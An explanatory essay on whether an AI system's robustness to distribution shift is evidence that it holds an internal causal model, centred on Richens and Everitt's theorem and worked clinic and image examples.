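# Can robustness under distribution shift serve as evidence of internal causal structure?

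## The question and the terms it needs

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning system's training data and the data it meets later. A system is robust when it still performs well despite that difference. Some researchers argue that robustness, if it is broad enough, is a sign of causal knowledge, because a system that keeps working when its environment changes must contain a model of what causes what in that environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, formalised the argument in a theorem about agents that adapt to many such changes. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data. If these claims hold, a tester could learn something about a system's internal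 structure from its performance alone.

A simple example shows why the inference needs care. Suppose two image classifiers have to tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs the cows mostly stand on grass and the camels on sand. (Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses a version of this standard example.) Classifier A relies on the shape of the animal, and classifier B on the colour of the ground. Both score 94 per cent on new photographs from another continent, taken with other cameras and in other weather, so both are robust to this shift. But the cows there also stand on grass, so the test could not show whether a classifier relied on the animal or the ground. A few photographs of cows on a beach would have revealed the difference. Researchers call a rule like B's a shortcut, meaning that it works on the usual test data but fails when an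 incidental correlation breaks.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, using the approach of recent publications. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a different source. The remaining half was also suspect, because some cues unrelated to lung disease, such as patient positioning, carried over from one dataset to the other.

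### Causal graphs, interventions and regret

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables that it directly affects. In the animal photographs, the region R affects which animal A appears and also which background B lies behind it. The graph therefore has the arrows R → A and R → B, and no arrow between A and B. Each variable comes with its probabilities given its direct causes, and the probability of any complete combination is the product of these:

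P(R, A, B) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(B | R)

Suppose half of the photographs are taken in pasture and half in desert. In pasture, 95 per cent of the animals are cows and 95 per cent of the backgrounds are grass; in desert, both figures are 5 per cent. The share of cows among photographs with a grass background is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5 per cent.

An intervention is a change imposed on a variable from outside. An editor who pastes grass behind every animal performs the intervention do(B = grass). To compute the resulting distribution, we delete the factor for the variable B and keep the others, which leaves P(R) × P(A | R). The share of cows among photographs with grass is now 50 per cent. Classifier B, which answers "cow" whenever it detects grass, drops to chance accuracy, while classifier A is unaffected. A causal model is a graph, together with its probabilities, for which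 this deletion rule gives the right answer under every intervention.

Richens and Everitt treat distribution shifts as interventions on the process that generates the data. Their definition includes "soft" interventions, which change a variable's probabilities without fixing its value, so it covers noisy inputs and objects that have moved within an image. They say that selection bias and changes in which variables exist do not fit this definition naturally.

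The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* illustrates with everyday cases. Association concerns what one observation suggests about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns the effect of an action, such as doubling a price. Past sales figures cannot settle that, since customers may behave differently under the new price. Counterfactuals concern how a past event would have turned out if something had been different, as when someone asks whether it was the aspirin that stopped a headache. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at higher levels. An ordinary test set, which samples the same distribution as the training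 data, sits at the level of association. A shift that a tester creates by changing a variable sits at the level of intervention, which is the main reason to hope that robustness carries causal information even though ordinary accuracy does not.

Performance after a shift should also be measured by regret, which is how much worse a system does than the best possible policy in the same environment. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does given what it observes. In symbols, regret is E[U | best policy] − E[U | actual policy], where U is the score the system is meant to maximise. Suppose fog makes a fifth of the photographs unreadable, so that no classifier could exceed 90 per cent accuracy. A classifier that scores 88 per cent then has a regret of two percentage points. In clear weather, where 99 per cent is attainable, the same score gives a regret of eleven points. Accuracy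 may therefore fall because the environment has become harder, and regret may grow even when accuracy is steady.

### Invariance and adaptation

A system can pass a shift test through invariance, using one fixed policy that works in every environment tested, or through adaptation, changing its policy correctly when the environment changes. Classifier A is invariant. Much of the research on generalisation across domains aims for invariance. For example, *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) states the problem as learning a single function on the training domains that keeps errors low on unseen ones.

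Richens and Everitt illustrate adaptation with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment, and who cannot experiment on them to learn what has changed. Suppose the treatment is a drug that lowers fever. A normal temperature is then much weaker evidence against infection than it would be on an ordinary ward, so the doctor has to give more weight to other signs. To make that correction without trial and error, the doctor needs to know that the drug lowers the fever without affecting the infection. The change of policy therefore carries information about an arrow in the causal graph, and a long series of correct changes would carry information about many.

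Where the best policy is the same in every environment, there is no such change to learn from. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees does the right thing in January and in April, in a stone house and in a wooden one. We can't tell from its record whether anything in the device corresponds to weather or insulation. Richens and Everitt's theorem excludes these tasks by assuming that some shift in the environment changes the best policy. Passing the beach test would show that classifier A does not depend on the ground, but not that it contains anything about why cows and grass go together.

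A fixed policy can even look robust while doing very little. In *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models*, Zhu, Qiao and Ran (2026) trained several kinds of network to infer which pairs of 12 interacting magnetic units were linked from a record of the units' behaviour over time. In the main setting, 25 of the 66 possible pairs were linked, so a network that always answered "no link" would score 41/66, or 62.1 per cent. The networks were trained on data from one temperature and tested on data from far colder and far hotter ones. One convolutional network's accuracy stayed fairly flat, near 63 per cent even in the coldest setting. A Transformer's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent at the training temperature to about 75 per cent in the cold, and fell below the convolutional network's in the heat. Judged by how little its accuracy changed, the convolutional network was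 the more robust of the two, but it predicted only about three links at every temperature. Zhu and colleagues found this by counting the predicted links as well as the correct answers.

### Encoded, represented, used

Saying that a system "contains" a causal model can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, the system's behaviour encodes the model, so someone who knew how the system would act in every situation could compute the model from that knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*, using an algorithm whose only input is the agent's policy. Under their assumptions, the model is identifiable from the policy, meaning that the policy determines it, in this case up to a bounded error. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability of each next state, given the present state and an action.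 A representation of only the present state, such as the positions of the pieces on a game board, does not qualify because it leaves out what a move would do.

Encoding a causal model requires very little of a system's internal structure. For example, a huge table could list the best action for every observation under every possible shift. If the theorem's assumptions hold, one could compute the causal model from this table, even though no entry in it would stand for a cause or an effect.

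A stronger claim is that the system represents the model, in the sense that its internal states carry the information. A still stronger claim is that it uses the model, so that those states drive its behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this distinction one of their five principles for research on the insides of networks. They cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. Usage varies, and philosophers often include use in the definition of representation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define a representation as having the function of encoding information and thereby driving appropriate behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's "use criterion", which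 requires the system to use the information to perform the task. The weaker sense of "represented" is more useful for sorting experiments, because many of them show only that information is present.

Researchers usually test whether a network contains information about a variable by using a probe, a small model that reads the variable from the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input). They run many inputs through the network, record the activations at one layer, and label each recording with the variable's true value, such as whether a patient has an infection. They then train the probe, often a linear classifier, to predict the label from the recording. If it succeeds on new inputs, the layer carries the information in a form the probe can extract, but the rest of the network may not extract it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated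 Complex Systems* (2026) notes that different mechanisms can produce identical probing accuracies.

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers intervene on its activations. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a different "donor" input, and check whether the output changes as predicted. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, did this with small networks that read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones is odd or even. Suppose a network has read 1, 0, 1, which has an even number of ones, and the donor string is 1, 0, 0, which has an odd number. The researcher copies the activations of a few chosen units from the donor run and lets the network continue with a single further 1. Without the copied activations, the network would answer "odd".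 If the chosen units carry the running count, it should now answer "even". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied both probes and interchange interventions to a network trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. The interventions were far more selective than the probes, identifying only a small number of locations that held the information in a way that affected the output.

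Interchange interventions reveal a further ambiguity in the phrase "internal causal structure". It can refer to a causal graph of the environment, whose variables are things like drugs, fevers and infections, or to a causal graph of the network's own computation, whose variables are activations. Researchers who study the second kind look for circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a particular computation. They may also claim a causal abstraction, meaning that a simpler causal model correctly describes what the network does when one intervenes on its parts. Either kind of knowledge can exist without the other. A researcher might trace classifier B's circuit for green ground in full detail, and so have an excellent causal account of the network, even though the network has no causal model of animals and landscapes. Hu and colleagues similarly warn scientists who hope to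 learn about nature from trained networks that a network's computations may be quite different from the process that produced its data, so a mechanism found inside it is at first only a hypothesis about the world.

### What counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(robust | causal model) / P(robust | no causal model)

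The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, an evaluator starts with a 20 per cent probability that a classifier has a causal model, which is odds of 1 to 4. Of the systems with a causal model, 95 per cent would pass the test on photographs from the new continent. Of those without one, 80 per cent would also pass, because cows still tend to appear on grass there. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.30 and the probability from 20 to about 23 per cent. If the test instead used photographs of cows on beaches and camels in meadows, 95 per cent of the systems with a causal model would still pass, but only 5 per cent of those without one would. The ratio would then be 19, the odds 4.75 to 1, and the probability about 83 per cent. The second test gives stronger evidence only because systems without a causal model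 fail it more often.

Repeating the easy test also helps little. Ten tests with a ratio of 1.19 would together give a ratio of more than 5 if they were independent, but tests that leave the same cue intact are far from independent. A shortcut that survived on one continent will probably survive on the next. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many widely used benchmarks are easy in this way, because their shifts do not disturb the harmful correlations. Failures can be more informative than the overall score. Williams and colleagues recommend that testers map edge cases and patterns of failure, since different algorithms tend to fail in different places.

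In the extreme case, behaviour provides no evidence about internal structure. He and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that have the same output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. For any experiment that sets the input and reads the output at that delay, the likelihood ratio between the two networks is exactly 1, however many trials there are. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Their example concerns how a network computes, and does not by itself show that behaviour provides no evidence about models of the environment.

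If, as the theorems imply, every system with low regret under all the required shifts encodes a causal model, then P(robust | no causal model) is zero and the likelihood ratio for encoding is infinite. That holds only for robustness to the whole class of shifts, which no finite test establishes, and only for the claim about encoding. When the hypothesis is that the system uses a causal model, the alternatives include systems that encode one without using it, and these would pass too. The same result can therefore be strong evidence that a system encodes a causal model and weak evidence that the system uses it.

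### The argument in steps

The case for reading internal structure off robustness has four steps:

1. The system is robust to a wide class of interventions on its environment.
2. Robustness of that breadth fixes a causal model of the environment.
3. Whatever fixes the model is inside the system.
4. The system uses it there to produce its behaviour.

The claim that a system is widely robust is empirical and hard to establish. The 2024 theorem requires low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, and under mixtures of those interventions, but a tester can try only a finite number. The step from such robustness to a causal model is proved mathematically, so disputes about it concern the proof's assumptions and how often real tasks meet them.

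Calling causal structure "internal" is a claim about where it is. A system that retrains in each new environment gets new information there, and its success may depend more on that information than on anything it had before. Richens and Everitt therefore exclude retraining and consider agents that know what has changed and must respond immediately. Similarly, if a system queries a database or consults a person, the causal knowledge may be in the database or the person. Even if everything happens inside the system, it may only be storing its whole policy, as in the example of the table.

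Whether a network uses a causal variable is the hardest thing to establish from its behaviour. A network might represent the infection, the fever and the drug in a form that a probe can read, but still base its diagnosis on a shortcut that agrees with them in every environment tested. An interchange intervention can distinguish the two cases by replacing the network's internal value for "infection" with the value from another input. This should change the diagnosis only if the network uses that variable.

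## The theorem that robust agents encode a causal model

The inference from broad robustness to a causal model relies on a theorem by Richens and Everitt. Its central idea is that two environments can produce identical data in ordinary conditions but require different decisions after a shift. If an agent makes good decisions after the shift, an observer can use those decisions to work out which of the two environments the agent is in.

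In their conference slides, Richens and Everitt describe a medical assistant whose training records come from people who take painkillers when they feel ill. The assistant then meets a patient who takes painkillers because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. In the records, painkiller use was good evidence of disease, but for this patient it is not.

### Two graphs for the same data

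An invented clinic shows the problem in numbers. Let Y = 1 mean that a patient has a stomach ulcer, and X = 1 that the patient takes painkillers every day. Of the patients, 40 per cent have an ulcer, and X equals Y with probability 0.8 whatever the value of Y. The agent sees X and guesses Y, scoring 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Ulcers hurt, so they may lead people to take painkillers (Y → X). Some painkillers also cause ulcers, so the arrow may run the other way (X → Y). Either graph fits the data exactly:

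Y → X: P(Y=1) = 0.4, P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.8, P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.2

X → Y: P(X=1) = 0.44, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.727, P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.143

Both sets of numbers give the same probability for every combination of X and Y. For example, in both, 32 per cent of patients have an ulcer and take painkillers. The best policy in the ordinary clinic is also to guess "ulcer" for exactly those patients who take painkillers, whichever set is correct. Now suppose the clinic gives painkillers to everyone, which is the intervention do(X = 1).

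| Shift | Best guess if X → Y | Best guess if Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| none | copy X (80% correct) | copy X (80% correct) |
| do(X = 1) | ulcer (72.7% correct) | no ulcer (60% correct) |
| do(X = 0) | no ulcer (85.7% correct) | no ulcer (60% correct) |

If painkillers cause ulcers, the new policy raises the ulcer rate to 72.7 per cent. If ulcers lead to painkiller use, the rate stays at 40 per cent and X no longer carries any information about ulcers. An agent that kept copying X would then be right for only 40 per cent of patients, a regret of 0.2. We can therefore tell the direction of the arrow from an agent's best guess under do(X = 1), but not from ordinary records, however many we have.

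Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is general, in what they call the causal hierarchy theorem. They describe an environment by a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random background factors. The models in which a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy settles every question at a higher level have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Association never settles every question about intervention, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

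In one of their examples, two fair coins determine whether a patient gets a treatment and whether the patient recovers. In the first version, one coin decides treatment and the other decides recovery, so treating everyone leaves the recovery rate at one half. In the second version, patients get the treatment if their coins match, and they recover if the first coin lands heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin lands tails and second lands heads, but they don't get it because their coins differ. The records look the same in both versions, with treatment and recovery independent, but in the second version treating everyone raises the recovery rate to three quarters. The theorem allows for learning causes from observations but implies that this takes additional assumptions.

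It also leaves open whether an agent needs causal knowledge to make good decisions, which might take far less than knowing every causal relation. Older work on transportability theory determines what causal knowledge lets one carry results over to a new environment, but only for cases where all prior assumptions are constraints on the causal graph. Richens and Everitt point out that neural networks can exploit many other regularities, which might be enough for low regret. Restricting agents to causal assumptions would have assumed the conclusion, so Richens and Everitt needed a proof that doesn't depend on how an agent learns.

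### The tasks and shifts that the theorem covers

In the theorem, each task is represented by a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with two extra kinds of node: a decision D, drawn as a square, and a utility U, drawn as a diamond. The other nodes are the environment's variables. Dashed arrows into D mark what the agent observes. The diagram gives no probabilities for D because the agent's policy supplies them. In the clinic example, a dashed arrow runs from X to D, and arrows run from D and Y to U, which is 1 when D = Y and 0 otherwise.

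The shifts must be chosen carefully, because describing a shift can presuppose part of the graph. For example, nobody can make ulcers depend on painkillers in a clinic where painkiller use already depends on ulcers, since the graph would then contain a loop. Richens and Everitt therefore use local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v) regardless of the values of other variables. If f is constant, this is do(X = x). f can also swap yes and no, or move an object ten pixels to the left. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with stated probabilities. For instance, adding noise to a measurement is a mixture of many small displacements. Richens and Everitt also count hiding some of the agent's inputs as a local intervention, and the proof uses this.

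The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the decision does not affect any part of the environment that affects the utility. Formally, no descendant of D is an ancestor of U, apart from U itself. Classification meets this condition, since labelling an X-ray does not change the patient's lungs. Most control tasks do not, because a robot's actions change the situation it is judged on. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites an extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan.

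The second assumption, which excludes the thermostat, is that the best policy depends on the probability distribution of the environment's variables. The agent therefore cannot observe everything its score depends on, since otherwise it could act on its observations alone under every shift. This means the theorem concerns decisions made under uncertainty. It does not apply to a classifier that always has a clear view of the animal it must name, however robust that classifier is.

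### The three theorems

Theorem 1 is about perfect agents, whose policies are optimal under every local intervention and every mixture of them. For almost all tasks that satisfy the two assumptions, knowing these policies is enough to determine the causal graph over all the ancestors of the utility, together with its probabilities. The ancestors include variables that the agent never observes, as well as variables like X in the Y → X clinic, which affect the utility only because the agent bases its decision on them.

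Theorem 2 allows the agent to make mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ under each of these shifts, one can recover an approximate causal model. The errors in the model's probabilities are zero when δ is zero and grow in proportion to δ while δ is small.

Theorem 3 is the converse, that a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to compute the best policy under any soft intervention and for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. If the model's probabilities are off by a small ε, the resulting regret grows in proportion to ε. An agent that copes with all the shifts in one task therefore encodes enough information to do well at every other task in the same environment.

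Together, the theorems show that learning to perform well under all these shifts is equivalent, in terms of information, to learning the causal model. In Pearl's hierarchy, the best policies contain only a small part of the information at the level of intervention, but they determine the rest of that level. Counterfactuals, the level above, require further assumptions, according to *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026).

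An agent trained only on the clinic's ordinary records cannot know what to guess under do(X = 1), however much data it has. If it reliably guesses right, it must have got the direction of the arrow from another source. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to transfer to new environments involves a hidden causal discovery problem. Unlabelled data from shifted environments can help solve it. For example, if painkiller use changes in a clinic where someone has changed the ulcer rate, then ulcers affect painkiller use.

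### How the proof recovers the graph

The proof treats the agent as an oracle. An investigator names an intervention, and the agent returns its policy for that intervention. A single answer shows which decision is best but not by how much. To get quantitative information, the investigator mixes two interventions and finds the weight at which the agent's choice switches.

Suppose the investigator in the clinic with Y → X does not know which way the arrow points. The unknown quantity is p, the probability of an ulcer under do(X = 1).

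1. The investigator asks for the policy under do(X = 1). The agent guesses "no ulcer", so p is below one half.
2. The investigator picks a second intervention that fixes every variable and makes the other guess correct. Here it is do(X = 1, Y = 1), under which every patient has an ulcer.
3. The investigator mixes the two, giving the second a weight q. The probability of an ulcer is now (1 − q)p + q. As q rises from zero, the agent keeps guessing "no ulcer" until this probability reaches one half, and then switches.
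4. The switch occurs at q = 1/6. Solving (1 − q)p + q = 1/2 gives p = (1/2 − q)/(1 − q) = 0.4.

The second intervention has to set X as well as Y. If it set only Y, some of those patients would not be taking painkillers, so seeing X = 1 would be a clue to which intervention had occurred, and the switch would occur at q = 1/5 instead.

The investigator then repeats the procedure for do(X = 0) and again finds 0.4, so painkillers have no effect on ulcers. In a clinic with X → Y, the two results would have differed. The agent would have guessed "ulcer" under do(X = 1), the investigator would have mixed in do(X = 1, Y = 0), and the switch at q = 5/16 would have given 0.727. For do(X = 0), a switch at q = 5/12 would have given 0.143.

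The investigator needs a different method to find out whether ulcers affect painkiller use, because the score does not depend directly on X. This method relies on the agent observing X. Let r be the probability that a patient takes painkillers under do(Y = 1). The investigator mixes do(Y = 1), with weight 1 − q, and do(X = 1, Y = 0), with weight q, and looks at the agent's guess for patients with X = 1. A share (1 − q)r of all patients take painkillers and have an ulcer, and a share q take painkillers and have none. The agent switches when the two shares are equal, which happens at q = 4/9, so r = q/(1 − q) = 0.8. The same procedure for do(Y = 0), with do(X = 1, Y = 1) as the second intervention, gives 0.2. Since these probabilities differ, there is an arrow from Y to X. The investigator has now recovered the whole model from four switch points in the agent's guesses, without seeing any record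 of X or Y.

In larger graphs, Richens and Everitt start with the direct causes of the utility and work upstream. At each variable, the switch point gives Q, the average advantage of one decision over another. The probabilities found so far give β′ and β″, the values that this advantage would take if the variable had one value or the other. The only unknown is then the probability of the first value:

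P(first value | direct causes) = (Q − β″) / (β′ − β″)

If a variable has more than two values, a local intervention can merge all but one of them, so there is still a single unknown. The proof first covers the variables that influence the utility, directly or through other variables, and then those that matter only because the agent observes them.

### What "almost all" leaves out

The formula fails if β′ and β″ are equal, because then changing the variable doesn't affect which decision is better. This is why the theorem includes the phrase "almost all". Richens and Everitt give an example in which X → Y → U. X sets only the spread of Y, whose average is always zero, and the utility is D + Y. Changing X changes the variance of the utility but not its expected value, so X can't be inferred from the agent's behaviour.

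Strictly speaking, the theorem's second assumption excludes this case, since the largest available D is always best. But another case satisfies both assumptions. Suppose an employee's income is a fixed salary plus the result of a bet, and the only decision is whether to take the bet. The best decision depends on the odds, as the second assumption requires, but never on the salary, so perfect decisions under every possible shift would reveal nothing about what determines the salary.

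Such cases require an exact coincidence in the parameters, and the proof shows that they take up no volume in the space of possible parameters, much as a line takes up no area in a square. If environments were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, such cases would have probability zero. But many environments don't arise this way. Games and software have rules with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and people often design payoffs as sums of separate parts. The theorem may still hold in such an environment, but "almost all" doesn't guarantee that it does.

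### Agents that make mistakes

An agent with some regret need not switch guesses at exactly the right point. Suppose the agent in the Y → X clinic may have a regret of up to 0.05. The two guesses are almost equally good near q = 1/6, so it may switch anywhere between q = 0.125 and q = 0.208. The recovered value of p then lies between 0.37 and 0.43, while the true value is 0.4. Doubling the permitted regret to 0.1 roughly doubles the error, and the recovered value then lies between 0.33 and 0.45. At a permitted regret of 0.2, the agent could guess "ulcer" under do(X = 1) in either clinic, so that answer would no longer distinguish the graphs.

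To recover the graph from such agents, Richens and Everitt draw an arrow only when the difference between two estimates is too large to be explained by their possible errors. The resulting graph contains no false arrows but may omit arrows for weak effects.

They tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables, X and Y, that affected the utility. They motivate this with a doctor deciding whether to prescribe pain relief to patients with two diseases that nobody can observe directly, although treatments can remove them. They drew the probabilities, the utility and the direction of the arrow between X and Y at random. The simulated agent took the better decision unless the worse one was also within the permitted regret, in which case it chose at random.

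The regret bound was a fraction of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. At a bound of 30 per cent, the procedure still found the right graph in about 90 per cent of the environments, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Errors in the graph and probabilities grew with the permitted regret, though apparently less than proportionally. In a few cases the sampling produced impossible probabilities, and the researchers substituted a random guess.

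Richens and Everitt constructed these agents' decisions from the true model of each environment and then added errors, rather than training the agents. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the procedure tolerates imperfect choices, at least with two variables, but it doesn't show how many trained networks have low enough regret for the procedure to work.

### The good regulator theorem

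The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system that produces events S, a regulator that responds with actions R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They counted regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when the outcome is always the same. They concluded that to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival, a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

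Conant and Ashby proved a more modest result, that the simplest of the best regulators chooses its action as a function of the system's state. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with different actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so this regulator was not among the best. If the different actions all lead to the same outcome, the random choice between them is unnecessary, and replacing it with a single action leaves exactly one action for each state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because it maps the system's states to its own actions. They acknowledge that equally successful regulators may lack such a mapping, but regard those as unnecessarily complex.

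A constant policy meets this definition. Suppose that closing a valve keeps the water in a tank at the same level however much it rains. If the valve is always closed, the water level has zero entropy, and the valve's position is trivially a function of the rainfall because it is the same for every amount of rain. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes this objection and repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, which counts as good regulation by the entropy criterion. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) gives a more recent version of the theorem that covers every good regulator but explicitly allows its model to be trivial.

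John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), objects that a regulator that just copies its input would count as a model, because Conant and Ashby's proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state. Wentworth repairs the theorem by having information arrive in two stages. The regulator first receives data about the system and must choose what to store. Later information determines which of many possible tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the best regulator that stores no more than it needs must store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states given the early data. The repaired theorem thus shows what the regulator holds in memory, but this is information about the system's present state, not about the effects of interventions.

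Richens and Everitt present their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Their second assumption excludes the closed valve, because no constant policy can be best under every shift if the best policy changes. They also draw their conclusion from how an agent's whole policy varies as the environment changes, whereas Conant and Ashby consider how a regulator's actions vary with the state of one system. The variation in policy yields arrows and probabilities, which a mapping from states to actions does not.

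### How demanding the premises are

The most conspicuous premise is that someone tells the agent which shift has occurred. The agent in the clinic receives "everyone now takes painkillers" along with the patient's data, while real systems usually have to detect such changes themselves. Richens and Everitt reply that known shifts are the easier case, so any knowledge they require is also required when the shift is unknown. An agent that can cope without being told can also be given the information and ignore it. Its performance will be the same, so the theorem applies to it.

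The reply is logically sound, but it does not show that agents without the information can meet the theorem's conditions. In the Y → X clinic, an agent that sees a single patient with X = 1 should guess "ulcer" in ordinary conditions and "no ulcer" under do(X = 1). If nothing else distinguishes the two situations, it has to treat them alike. It can keep its regret to 0.1 in both by guessing at random, but without more information no policy can keep it lower in both. The agent can do better only by detecting the shift, for instance after seeing fifty consecutive patients who take painkillers. Richens and Everitt's reply also covers this case if the policy based on the inferred shift has low regret. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies agents that receive no label for the shift and must rely on their own history.

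The theorem also requires the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable. Suppose a tester in the X → Y clinic changed only painkiller use. Copying X would then have zero regret under every shift, and it still would if the ulcer rate among painkiller users were 60 or 95 per cent instead of 72.7. The tester could infer the direction of the arrow from this behaviour, but would have to intervene on ulcers too to find the probabilities.

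The theorem requires low regret under every possible distribution of the environment's variables, because all of them can be produced by setting the variables to any combination of values and mixing those combinations in any proportions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* notes that this is a condition on the agent's worst performance, and proves a related result from average performance. The amount of testing also grows quickly with the number of variables, because the proof characterises each variable by its probabilities under every setting of the others. For n variables with two values each, that takes up to n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ switch points, which is 4 for the clinic, 5,120 for ten variables and more than ten million for twenty. Richens and Everitt acknowledge how much they require, and expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they did not prove a general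 result of that kind.

The investigator must also know the variables, the utility function, and what the agent observes before the procedure can recover the arrows and probabilities. This requirement matters little for the clinic, but when a network receives an image as a million numbers, someone has to decide that "animal" and "background" are the variables to intervene on. The recovered model is in the investigator's terms, and the proof doesn't show that the network divides up the world in the same way.

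The list must also include every common cause of the variables on it. In the photographs of cows and camels, the region determines both the animal and the background. An investigator who listed only the animal and the background would find that changing either one does not affect the other. If they assumed the list was complete, they would wrongly conclude that the two are independent and that half of the photographs with grass show cows, when 90.5 per cent do. They would make this error even if the agent's decisions were perfect.

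## Later theorems under weaker assumptions

The theorem by Richens and Everitt covers agents whose decisions leave the environment unchanged and who do well under every relevant shift. Several researchers have since proved versions that assume less. Some let the agent's actions affect the environment, or vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Others cover agents that act at random, see only part of the situation, or do well only on average. Under these weaker assumptions, an investigator can usually recover less of the causal model or recover it less accurately.

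### Actions that change the environment

Some agents change their environment when they act, as a factory robot does when it picks up tools and alters the things it works on. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that such agents must also have learned a causal model if they adapt to distribution shifts. They use "mediation" for cases where a decision affects the score through the environment.

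*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), a shorter version of the work, includes an example in which an investigator wants to know whether a variable X affects another variable, Y. The agent's decision D affects X, and the agent scores when D matches Y. (The paper writes the score as "D AND Y", but its calculation only works if the score rewards a match.) D might influence Y through X, so the investigator first sets X to 0, which cuts that route, and can then use the switch-point method from the original theorem. The method gives a probability of 0.7 that Y = 0 when X is set to 0, and 0.1 when X is set to 1, so X affects Y.

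The investigator has to know more in advance than in the original theorem, including every direct cause of the score, the direct causes and effects of the decision, and the other direct causes of those effects. The short version's algorithm then recovers the graph and the probabilities of every variable except the decision's direct effects. For a robot arm, it doesn't recover how often the arm keeps hold of what it grips. The algorithm also requires a perfect agent. The only error then comes from estimating the switch points by sampling, but the short version gives no bound for agents that make mistakes.

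The method extends to groups of agents. The investigator can recover the model from a single robust agent if the others follow fixed policies, because the investigator can then treat their decisions as ordinary variables. That model is enough to compute the best policies for the other agents.

### New goals in a single environment

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal instead. The environment has a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For a failure rate δ, the agent's chance of success on every goal up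 to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

To extract a transition probability, the investigator uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot gets through a stiff door on 70 per cent of its pushes, and the investigator wants to find this figure. The robot's goal is either to show a green light and then get through on at most k of ten pushes, or to show a red light and then get through on more than k, returning to the door after each push. The robot can't change the door, so it does best by picking the likelier option at the start.

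With k = 6, the green option has a 35 per cent chance of success and the red option 65 per cent, so the robot shows red. With k = 7, green has a 62 per cent chance and red 38 per cent, so it shows green. The investigator sees the switch at 7 and estimates the probability as (7 − ½)/10, or 0.65. Any true value between about 0.65 and 0.74 would have produced the same switch, so a finer estimate requires more pushes.

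Even a poor agent reveals something. A robot with a failure rate of 50 per cent would still have to switch at 6, 7 or 8, because for any other k one option is more than twice as likely to succeed as the other. In general, if P is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because returning to the door and getting through it count separately and the light adds one more. At that depth, the error bound for the door is 0.145 if the agent is perfect. At depth 201, which is a hundred pushes, it is 0.046. An agent with a failure rate of 90 per cent at depth 201 has the same bound as a perfect agent at depth 21, so depth can compensate for a high failure rate. When the failure rate is small and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Rare events remain uncertain, however. If something happens 1 per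 cent of the time, the bound at depth 201 is about as large as the probability itself, even for a perfect agent.

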